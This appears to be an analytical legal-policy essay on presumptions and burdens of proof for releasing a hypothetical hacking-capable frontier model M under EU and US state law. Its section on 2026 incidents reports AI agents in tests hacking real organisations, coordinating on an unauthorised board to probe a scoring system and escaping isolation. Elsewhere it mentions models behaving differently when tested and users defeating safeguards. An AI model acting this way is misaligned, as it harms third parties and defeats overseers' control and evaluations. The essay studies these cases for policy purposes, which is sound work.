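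The Commission then decides whether the arguments are "sufficiently substantiated". If they are not, it must reject them, and M counts as a model with systemic risk. The developer therefore bears the burden of persuasion, as in Morgan's view of presumptions, although the Act does not state the standard of proof as a level of confidence. Under a separate procedure, providers of models that the Commission has designated on its own initiative can ask for a reassessment after six months if they have new and detailed reasons.

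If the developer rebuts the presumption, it avoids the extra duties but must still document M and have a copyright policy. If the rebuttal fails, the developer can still release M. The presumption only determines how much safety work the developer must do, so a failed rebuttal has much milder consequences than under the invented rule, which keeps M off the market.

There seems to be no public record of any provider attempting this rebuttal. This is weak evidence that none has, since the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk but need not publish the arguments it receives. Large laboratories may also see little point in trying, because a company that advertises its model as the best in the world would have to tell the Commission that the model is unexceptional.

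### Is the model report a safety case?

The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025, sets out most of what the extra duties mean in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may follow the code or show another way that they comply with the Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models submit a Safety and Security Model Report before release. The report covers the risks they identified, how they analysed and reduced them, how the model behaves, and what outside evaluators found.

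The report has much in common with a safety case, since it contains a claim, an argument, evidence and an early statement of what could defeat the claim. Before going ahead, the developer must decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has set out and justified in advance. Under the code, the developer must explain in the report why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

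M's developer might set a tier for models that can break into a company network unaided, and argue that M is below it. The failed attempts alone would not be enough to support this, because the code requires a safety margin. According to the Future of Life Institute, the margin must allow for testers who failed to bring out everything the model can do, abilities that emerge after the assessment, and users who get around the safeguards. The regulator had much the same doubts about M at the start.

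But the developer chooses the criteria and decides whether its own model meets them. It could define the tier as being able to break into a large bank unaided, which M is even further from doing. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, can question the choice, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information or access and to have a model recalled. However, M can go on sale without the Commission having approved the report. A provider could write its model report as a full safety case, but the code would also allow a report organised by topic, in which the reader has to work out how each test result supports the conclusion.

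Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but they are presumed to comply only if they follow the standard.

### What a provider gains by following a standard

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, an AI system that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. An authority that still thinks the system is unlawful has to show a fault in the system or the standard.

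This presumption favours providers, unlike the one for large models. A legal duty to make a system "appropriately accurate" doesn't tell a provider of hiring software how to comply, whereas a standard can specify which tests to run. But the presumption is only as good as the standard. If the standard requires providers to compare rejection rates for men and women but not for older and younger applicants, a system that rejects everyone over fifty could pass. The Act partly addresses this by letting an authority demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with every rule but still endangers people.

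Standards can also determine whether a system needs an outside assessment before it goes on sale. A provider of biometric identification can assess its own system if it has applied harmonised standards, but must otherwise use an independent assessment body. In 2026 the European Union put the AI Office in charge of these outside assessments where the same company makes both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The office must delegate the work to independent bodies, which test whether the system may be sold. European AI law therefore requires something like approval for a few kinds of product, but not for M.

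The 2026 amendments also include a provision that may be stronger than a presumption. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the EU's separate cybersecurity law "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. "Deemed" usually leaves no room for contrary evidence, so an authority would presumably have to argue that the system had not met those conditions.

### Defective products

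The new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Suppose an attacker uses M to lock a hospital's records, and a patient is injured because the doctors can't see her allergies. The patient can claim under the directive, but the hospital can't, because the directive compensates only natural persons. By default, Article 10 requires her to prove her injury, a defect in M and the causal link between them.

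She would struggle to prove her case because the developer has the logs. The directive therefore lets her ask a court to order disclosure if her claim is plausible. If the developer refuses, Article 10 requires the court to presume that M was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that M broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused her injury. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect.

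A broader presumption covers complicated cases. If the patient would still face excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link after disclosure, especially because the technology is complex, she only has to show that it is likely. The court must then presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

M may not have been defective, since it did exactly what it was good at. The court would have to decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect from such a product, including when somebody foreseeably misuses it. If it decides that a publicly sold hacking agent should have refused the attacker's requests, the presumptions would help the patient, but they may not help her much if M's safeguards were as good as anyone could expect. The attacker's crime doesn't by itself excuse the developer, because a manufacturer remains fully liable when a third party's act and a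 defect together cause the damage.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped the hospital. It covered claims for carelessness by organisations as well as individuals, and its main device was a presumption of causation. If the hospital had proved that the developer was careless, that the carelessness had probably influenced what M did, and that M's output had led to the damage, the court would have presumed that the carelessness caused that output. For a system outside the Act's high-risk list, such as M, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the causal link excessively hard to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it did so later that year. The hospital must therefore rely on national law, which varies between countries.

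### Presuming that the developer was careful

Colorado's 2024 AI Act used a presumption to protect companies. It covered AI that makes, or substantially contributes to, important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats groups. Under the Act (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), a developer was presumed to have used reasonable care if it gave its customers information about the system and the documents they needed for their own impact assessments, published a summary of how it managed the risks, and reported discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it. Companies using the systems had a similar presumption with a longer list of conditions, including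 a yearly review.

Most of these trigger facts are easy to check, but few of them are evidence that a hiring program treats women fairly. If a developer published an excellent summary of a bad system, the attorney general, who alone could enforce the Act, would have had to show that the developer was careless despite its paperwork. Unlike the presumption, which helped companies that had followed the rules, the Act's affirmative defence could protect a company that had broken them, provided it followed a recognised risk management framework and took specified steps to find and correct violations.

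None of this took effect, because Colorado replaced the Act a few weeks before its starting date of 30 June 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that businesses had objected to the burden and that Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to stop the Act. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although the firm warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it.

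The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the earlier law and contains no general duty of reasonable care, so the old presumption no longer applies. Companies must instead tell people when automated technology materially influences a decision about them, and explain any bad outcome within 30 days. Where commercially reasonable, a rejected applicant can ask for review by a person with the power to overturn the decision. If a company breaks the rules and the problem can be fixed, the attorney general must usually give it 60 days to fix it. This may protect companies about as well as the presumption did, without presuming that they took reasonable care.

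California's SB 813 shows how much the legal form matters, because legislators changed it several times before it became law. The March 2025 version would have let private organisations certify AI models, and made a certificate an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. A developer could have defeated a claim by proving that its model was certified when the harm occurred, even if the claimant proved that the developer had been careless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) reasonably called this immunity, and warned that immunity removes a reason to be careful. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

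By May 2025 the defence had become a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had used reasonable care. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records that a plaintiff could overcome it by "the introduction of admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". That sounds like Thayer's "bursting bubble" theory, under which a presumption disappears once contrary evidence is introduced. Such a presumption would have given developers surprisingly little, because a plaintiff who alleges carelessness normally has to prove it anyway. A plaintiff with no evidence of carelessness would lose with or without the presumption, and if the plaintiff had some, the presumption might disappear. The certificate itself might still have impressed a jury.

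The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 makes an audit under the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It contains no presumption or defence. If the hospital sues, the developer can show the court a favourable audit of M, and the hospital can argue that the auditor missed something. An unfavourable audit would also be relevant, so a developer takes some risk by ordering an audit.

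The law doesn't require anyone to order an audit. A state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. These auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a more ambitious draft from that summer, in which a new commission would have written both minimum and advanced safety standards. The commission and the two levels of standards were later dropped.

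### The chatbot bill that California's governor vetoed

California came closer to a prohibition with AB 1064, a 2025 bill on companion chatbots, programs that hold humanlike conversations and act as a friend or partner. In May 2025 the California Senate Appropriations Committee still described it as a bill about criteria for estimating the risk that AI systems pose to children. But the final version prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations.

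In form, the bill was a ban with a condition that a company could meet, but the word "capable" made the condition hard to satisfy. If a company showed that its chatbot had never encouraged self-harm in a million test conversations, a lawyer could answer that it had the same underlying language model as every other chatbot and that a determined teenager would eventually get it to misbehave. The company would need an inability argument, but it would only have evidence of good behaviour. The bill also had no procedure for settling the question beforehand, so a company would have had to decide for itself whether it met the condition and wait to see whether anyone sued.

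Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying that restrictions this broad could unintentionally ban minors from using such products altogether. He had a point about the wording, since a condition that chatbots pass a specified test, with a stated failure rate, would have been harder to describe as a total ban. Supporters could fairly reply that a rule for a product aimed at lonely children should be too strict rather than too weak.

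### Disclosure and audits without approval

The main American state laws on frontier models avoid presumptions of danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so developers have no presumption to rebut. Europe also uses a compute threshold, but the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not belong in the regulated category, for example because it only translates novels. A fixed threshold is workable in California because the law requires less of developers than the European rules do.

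A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to convince any official that the model is safe. In July 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the state had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, and SB 813 did not change that.

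The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state would have had to prove the risk, so the prohibition was not a presumption against the developer. Later amendments removed it and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. These laws and Illinois's SB 315 require disclosure or audits, but they do not require developers to get anyone's approval before release. Proposals that would require approval, including the draft federal bills and an Australian plan, are not law.

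M was trained with 2.4 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model under California law. If its developer is large enough, the developer must publish its framework and a report summarising its assessment of M's catastrophic risks. It can then put M on sale the same day, without waiting for the regulator to review them.

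## Justifying a rule before harm has occurred

A law that kept M off the market until its developer had shown it to be safe enough would restrict a product that has harmed no one, and probably many models that would never cause harm. Lawyers call such a rule prophylactic. It forbids some harmless conduct as well as harmful conduct, because nobody can reliably identify the harmful cases in time. Speed limits are an example. A skilled driver on an empty road may be safe at 100 miles an hour, but the police can't assess every driver's skill, so everyone has the same limit.

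### The police warning and the trustee's profit

Much of the American debate about prophylactic rules concerns the Miranda warning. Since 1966 the police have had to tell suspects in custody, before questioning them, that they may stay silent, that the prosecution can use their words against them, and that they may have a lawyer. The Fifth Amendment forbids only forcing people to testify against themselves. Some suspects would confess freely without a warning, but prosecutors generally can't use those confessions to prove their case. Caminker (2001) notes that such rules seem to "overprotect" the right behind them.

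Strauss (1988) argued in *The Ubiquity of Prophylactic Rules* that constitutional law is full of rules that go further than the Constitution, in reply to critics who thought courts should not make them. A judge deciding afterwards whether a confession was voluntary will often get it wrong, because the only witnesses are usually the suspect and the police. Judges who know this may do better with a simple rule, even if it excludes some voluntary confessions. Strauss explained free speech law the same way. Courts distrust nearly every law that singles out speech for its content, even though some are harmless, because judges can't reliably tell when officials are suppressing views they dislike.

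A deputy sheriff questioned Terence Tekoh, a nursing assistant, about a patient's accusation of sexual assault without giving him a Miranda warning. Tekoh wrote an apology, which prosecutors used at his trial, but the jury acquitted him. He then sued the deputy for violating his constitutional rights. In *Vega v. Tekoh* (2022), six US Supreme Court justices ruled against him, because a breach of the Miranda rules is not necessarily a breach of the Fifth Amendment, and because courts should apply a prophylactic rule that they created only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The Court had already let prosecutors use a statement taken without the warning to challenge a defendant who tells a different story in court. Miranda also left Congress and the states free to adopt other procedures that worked at least as well. An AI statute could similarly let developers use equally effective safeguards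 that the legislature hadn't thought of.

Under English law, trustees, company directors and others who owe a duty of loyalty must hand over any profit they make from their position, unless the person they serve has given informed consent. This prophylactic rule applies even if they acted in good faith and the trust benefited, as Mondaq's *Fiduciary Duty and Profits* explains. A beneficiary can rarely find out whether a trustee's private interest influenced a decision.

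In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025), people in senior positions had taken a business opportunity from the firms they served. They asked the UK Supreme Court to let people in their position keep any profit they could have made without breaking their duty. All seven judges rejected the appeal. Lord Briggs, in the leading judgment, reasoned that the rule requiring such people to give up their profit deters disloyalty mainly because the loss is inevitable, and that the proposed defence would weaken that deterrent. Judges can soften the result by granting an allowance for the person's work and skill.

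A legislature has more freedom than a court to make rules like these, so Strauss's opponents would have less to object to in an AI statute. But the legislature still needs a good reason to restrict M, and the argument for doing so has four premises:

1. M, or a model like it, could cause grave harm.
2. Nobody can reliably tell in time which models will cause it.
3. Remedies after the event would not be enough.
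4. The cost to harmless models is tolerable.

### How likely the grave harm has to be

A critic can accept that a mass attack on hospitals would be grave and still object that nobody has shown that M makes such an attack likely. If an imaginable disaster were enough to justify a rule, a legislature could restrict almost any new technology.

American law already limits how far an agency may regulate because harm is merely possible. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. It had good evidence of harm at much higher levels but little at or below ten parts per million. OSHA reasoned that nobody had established a safe level for a substance that causes cancer, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

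The Supreme Court rejected OSHA's new benzene limit of one part per million in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Benzene case. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, read the statute as requiring OSHA to show first that the old limit more likely than not left workers facing a significant risk. He thought that a reasonable person would ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of death but might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance. OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that workers would bear the risk until scientists knew more. OSHA later estimated the risk and adopted the same limit in 1987, so the requirement only delayed the rule.

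If Congress told an agency to make whatever rules were reasonably necessary for AI safety, M's developer would certainly cite the Benzene case. The agency would struggle to show whether M's chance of contributing to a mass attack is closer to one in a thousand or one in a billion. But the plurality was interpreting one statute, and Congress can write another without this requirement, as it had already done for food additives that cause cancer. Congress could itself decide that models above a certain test score are dangerous enough to restrict. The case is therefore mainly a reason not to give an agency vague powers.

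A plausible account of how a model could cause harm seems a reasonable minimum for persuading Congress to adopt a rule. A precise probability seems too much to ask for, since there are no past cases from which to calculate one. There is a plausible account for M, because it finds software flaws and attackers use such flaws to break into hospitals' computer systems. There is no such account for a model that only translates novels, even a very large one.

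### What a clean record proves

A developer might propose to let an AI system work under supervision for a while and treat a clean record as proof that the system is harmless. The value of such a record as evidence depends on its length.

Let *p* be the chance that M causes serious harm in any one task, and assume that the tasks are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance of completing *n* tasks without harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so the highest value they cannot rule out is:

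*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 tasks without a harmful result, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful results is 0.3%, or about one in 333. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 tasks without a harmful result, or about 474,000 in total if one task produces harm. Even that rate may be too high. If customers gave M a million tasks a day, it would mean ten harmful results every day.

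A short record without accidents is weak evidence of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. At the 95% confidence level, nine safe flights are consistent with a chance of loss as high as 28% per flight.

An AI developer could run 300,000 tasks by using many copies of M at once. If each task takes an hour, one copy would need 34 years, but a thousand copies could finish in under two weeks. Making the tasks independent is much harder. Suppose the developer writes 300 scenarios and runs each one 1,000 times. If M's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, these runs amount to only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1%.

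In practice the repetitions would add some information. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* measures how similar the results within a scenario are. With *r* at 0.1, the 300,000 runs are equivalent to about 3,000 independent ones. The upper bound is then about one in 1,000, a hundred times higher than if all the runs were independent.

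Attackers cause a more serious problem because they don't choose requests at random. They search for one that gets past M's safeguards, then use it repeatedly and share it. Every copy of M has the same weakness, so thousands could fail at once. Customers will also connect M to software that didn't exist during the tests, and M might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Running the same tests more times would not remove any of these doubts.

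The developer can answer that a track record is only one kind of evidence, and that an inability argument doesn't depend on counting harmless tasks. But if the testers were less capable than real attackers, the inability argument is weak too, and the regulator can't tell M apart from a dangerous model by watching it behave well.

The same ignorance also makes the rule harder to defend, because a regulator that can't identify the dangerous models doesn't know how many harmless ones it is keeping off the market. In Strauss's example, judges know from long experience that the police sometimes force confessions, but nobody has comparable experience of models like M.

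### When damages come too late

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Shavell (1984) identified four considerations for comparing liability with safety regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

Two of these favour liability for M. The developer knows more about its model than the regulator does, and courts deal only with models that cause harm, whereas a regulator has to examine all of them. The other two favour regulation. Suppose M has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that causes $50 billion in damage, and its developer is worth $5 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is only $50 million. If investigators would trace the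 attack to M only half the time, the expected payment falls to $25 million. Society would benefit from a $100 million safeguard that removed the danger, but the developer would lose money by buying it.

Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, because an insurer with enough money would charge a careless developer more. But the insurer would have to set premiums without data on past losses and would probably cap its payouts. Shavell concluded that activities involving serious hazards to health or the environment should face direct restrictions. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Regulators make mistakes because they know too little about the risk, and liability is too weak when defendants escape a lawsuit or can't pay. Restricting M's release therefore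 wouldn't justify protecting its developer from later lawsuits.

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that existing law on fraud, injury, contract and crime can deal with new technology, and that judges should develop it case by case. If a court ordered M's developer to compensate a hospital, other developers would learn from the judgment, and no legislator would have had to predict how AI would develop. This approach works well for harms that are fairly small, frequent and easy to trace. It is much less convincing for a catastrophe, because developers would get their first lesson from the courts only after the catastrophe had happened.

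The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why irreversible decisions deserve extra caution. They considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knew how valuable it would be if left alone. Since development can't easily be undone, preserving the area keeps both options open. This gives preservation an additional value, which they called quasi-option value, as long as people expect to learn something useful while they wait.

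Releasing M's weights, the numbers that make up the model, would be a decision of this kind because the developer could never recall every copy. Suppose M is probably harmless, and a year of testing would show whether it is. The amounts in the table are invented.

| Decision | M is harmless (90% likely) | M is dangerous (10% likely) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | Gain of 100 | Loss of 500 | Gain of 40 |
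| Test for a year, then decide | Gain of 90 | No release, so 0 | Gain of 81 |

Releasing M now would do more good than harm on average, but waiting is about twice as good. This result depends on both irreversibility and learning. If the developer kept M on its own servers and could switch it off after a loss of only 20, releasing it now would be worth 88, more than waiting. Waiting would also be worse if the year of testing revealed nothing, because the regulator would face the same gamble a year later with less to gain. So the argument for delay is strong for a model whose weights anyone can download, provided that somebody uses the time to test it.

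### What the rule costs harmless models

The state loses some confessions because of the Miranda rule, and the rule for trustees costs some honest people money. Keeping M off the market could do more harm than either rule does, because hospitals would lose a tool for finding flaws in their own software.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has based a general objection to the precautionary principle on this kind of drawback. Few people disagree with the weak form of the principle, which is that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing about a serious threat. Under the strong form, nobody may take a step that could cause serious harm until they have shown it to be safe. Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids every option, including regulation. A regulator would have to keep M off the market because an attacker might use it, but would also have to allow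 it because, without M, a flaw might go unrepaired until an attacker found it some other way. People who think the principle gives clear advice have usually overlooked the danger of being without the new technology.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner drew on the work of John Rawls to defend a narrower principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Under this principle, decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only when they lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and face alternatives with possible outcomes they could not accept. The outcomes they consider must also be realistic. The principle avoids Sunstein's objection because it doesn't apply when the dangers of acting and not acting are equally bad. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophe.

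M only partly meets Gardiner's conditions. The probabilities are unreliable and a mass attack is realistic, but the possible gains matter a great deal to hospitals. If another company is about to release a similar model, the worst outcome of refusing M may also be a mass attack. Superintelligence fits the conditions better if one agrees with Tegmark that controllable AI tools would provide most of the benefits in the meantime. But someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases would deny that the gains are minor. Gardiner's principle clarifies this disagreement but can't settle it.

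Dickinson also warns of problems that outlast the delay to any one product. Large companies can influence the rules meant to control them, and rules written too early may protect those companies from newer competitors. Changing a rule may also be so slow and legally risky that agencies leave an outdated one in place, or rely on informal guidance that is harder for the public to challenge. These concerns are realistic. Anthropic drafted a federal bill that would regulate Anthropic, and the sponsor of California's SB 813 hoped to become a certifier under it. A legislature can reduce these risks by setting an expiry date, limiting the rule to models with a plausible route to grave harm, and letting developers use evidence to show that the rule should not apply to them. Whether a rebuttable presumption does less harm overall than a ban is a separate question, which depends on how often the regulator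 would make mistakes.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They wanted a high standard of evidence about risks before policymakers adopted "highly committal" measures. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models.

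Casper and colleagues responded that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but subtler prejudices remain in the words it associates with that group. And most academic computer scientists have worked for or received money from large technology companies. If policymakers wait, they may therefore get more evidence about whatever is easy to study or convenient to publish.

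Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Keeping M off the market is substantive, while requiring its developer to register M and report its test results is a process rule. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules at once. They list fifteen aims that would help governments learn more, including outside risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

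The paper also explains why companies may not produce this evidence voluntarily. Lawyers warn engineers against describing dangers in emails, because a claimant's lawyer may later read them out in court. If the law requires every developer to document the risks, a company can't protect itself by having nothing on paper, and courts can compare its precautions with those of its competitors. Companies might object that this information will lead to stricter laws later. The paper answers that legislators would then be acting on evidence, as advocates of evidence-based policy want.

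The paper's comparison with the tobacco industry is less persuasive. It quotes a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act without reasonably positive evidence, which resembles some recent statements about AI. But the U.S. Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence, whereas people who doubt that M will cause a catastrophe can fairly point out that nobody has seen one. The paper also criticises Bommasani and his co-authors because five of them had undisclosed ties to AI companies. Those ties are a good reason to check their argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

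The two sides now agree on a great deal about process rules. By 2025, leading advocates of evidence-based policy were recommending that governments encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more about their safety practices, track harm after release, and protect independent researchers from lawsuits. They also acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to delay regulation.

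They still put more weight on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. If attackers can already use an equally good model, keeping a new one off the market achieves little. Assessing marginal risk is sensible for a single model, but regulators could go wrong by assessing it separately for each new one. Ten models in a row might each be only slightly more dangerous than the last, yet the tenth could be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Regulators can avoid this by comparing every new model with the same baseline.

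Some advocates also favour agreeing in advance on how to respond to a particular finding. A legislature might decide now that if any model gets through a simulated company network unaided, models with that ability must stay off the market until their developers show that the safeguards work. People who disagree about when a model will first do this could still support the rule.

Dickinson would be wary of both sides' proposals. He sees a pattern going back to the printing press, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws against it. His examples include elevators, comic books and video games, and the fears about those do look excessive now. Casper and colleagues list tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change as cases where governments acted too late. Each list supports its authors' view because it leaves out counterexamples. Together, the lists suggest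 that people often overestimate some new dangers and underestimate others, which is a reason to prefer restrictions that regulators can lift in response to evidence.

The argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* therefore supports disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 more strongly than it supports a rule keeping M off the market. A rebuttable presumption has features of both. It is substantive, because M stays unreleased, but it also gives the developer a strong reason to produce the evidence that regulators lack. Its supporters still have to justify the restriction, and they can't do so merely by pointing out how little anyone knows.

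### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, this debate was largely about harm that AI systems might cause. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

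Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), one model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. AP reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed U.S. government websites over the summer.

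These incidents had real victims, so unauthorised hacking by AI agents is no longer hypothetical. They also support the premise that nobody can reliably identify dangerous systems in time. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, even though it had the logs and good reason to check them. Hugging Face had made the attack public four days earlier. Agents that send one another thousands of messages are also not independent trials, so a calculation that treated them as 1,200 separate tests would be badly wrong.

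People can disagree about how much the incidents reveal about catastrophic risk. Baker Botts observed that no AI incident has yet caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, and these incidents caused far less harm than that. A sceptic can add that the agents were taking hacking tests, that some of the tests were badly set up, and that companies can correct such mistakes. A more worried reader can reply that the agents attacked organisations nobody had asked them to attack, and that more capable agents could do the same to a hospital or a power company.

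The disagreement is about how much more likely such incidents would be if AI systems were on course to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a regulator had put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. If the incidents were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not, the regulator should now put the chance at about 10%. If they were ten times as likely, it should be about 34%. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these figures, although either would justify more concern than before.

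A rule about public release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, because they happened while the developers were testing their own systems. The invented presumption for M has the same gap, since it lets the developer use M inside the company while the regulator decides. A legislature responding to these incidents would also need rules for internal testing, such as requirements to isolate systems securely from the internet and report any escape.

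## Who must prove what before a powerful model is released

A legislature that wants to restrict models like M before they do harm must also decide which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Some proposals put the burden of proof on the developer, others put it on the government, and a few leave the question open. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have each made proposals, and the resulting rules would apply to all three companies.

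### Showing that the risk is below a limit

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose putting the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator would list the kinds of harm it worries about and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. The developer would then have to show that its work keeps every risk below its limit. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough.

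The paper gives illustrative limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major security crisis caused by AI-enabled biological weapons or hacking, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

A regulator would have to specify a time period for these figures and decide whether they apply to each model or to all models together. If ten companies each released five models a year, and each model carried a risk of 1 in 100,000, the combined risk would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. The limit for economic shock raises a further problem, because the size of a shock depends on how well society has prepared and on what other companies release, and M's developer controls neither.

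The paper divides technical evidence into behavioural, cognitive and developmental evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from what a model does, such as M's failed break-ins and its refusals. In a sandwiching experiment, a novice programmer would rate M's software repairs during training. An expert would then check whether M had learned to repair software or only to produce repairs that look right to a novice.

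Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. Testers might train some models to disobey whenever nobody seems to be watching, then give the developer 100 models that behave identically on a set of tasks, without saying how many are disobedient. If the developer can identify the disobedient ones by examining their internal workings, its claim to understand model M becomes more believable. Developmental evidence comes from how the developer built the model, and would ideally include a mathematical proof that the model stays within certain limits. According to the paper, as of 2024 research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and there were few formal guarantees for frontier models.

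The developer would also need evidence about its own organisation, such as whether it can stop thieves from copying M's weights.

None of this evidence directly yields a probability, but the developer could try to calculate one from several estimates. Suppose it estimates a 1 in 10 chance that a capable group tries to use M for a mass attack, a 1 in 100 chance that the group gets past the safeguards, and a 1 in 100 chance that M then makes the difference between failure and success. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000. But the groups that try may also be the best at getting past safeguards. If their chance of doing so is 1 in 5, the risk rises to 1 in 5,000. The developer's whole analysis may also be wrong. If there is a 1% chance of that, and a 1 in 100 risk of disaster in that case, this alone adds 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit.

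A regulator that took a limit of 1 in 100,000 literally would therefore probably never allow M's release. It could choose a looser limit, or accept a judgement in words instead of a number.

In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale make a related proposal to treat high-risk AI systems as unlawful by default. The developer would have to show that its system has a legitimate purpose and is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate. The developer of a good hiring program could meet much of this burden by running the program on old applications. But the requirement of a legitimate purpose goes beyond safety. A program that predicts which employees will join a trade union would presumably fail it, even if the predictions were accurate.

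### Safeguards before the next threshold

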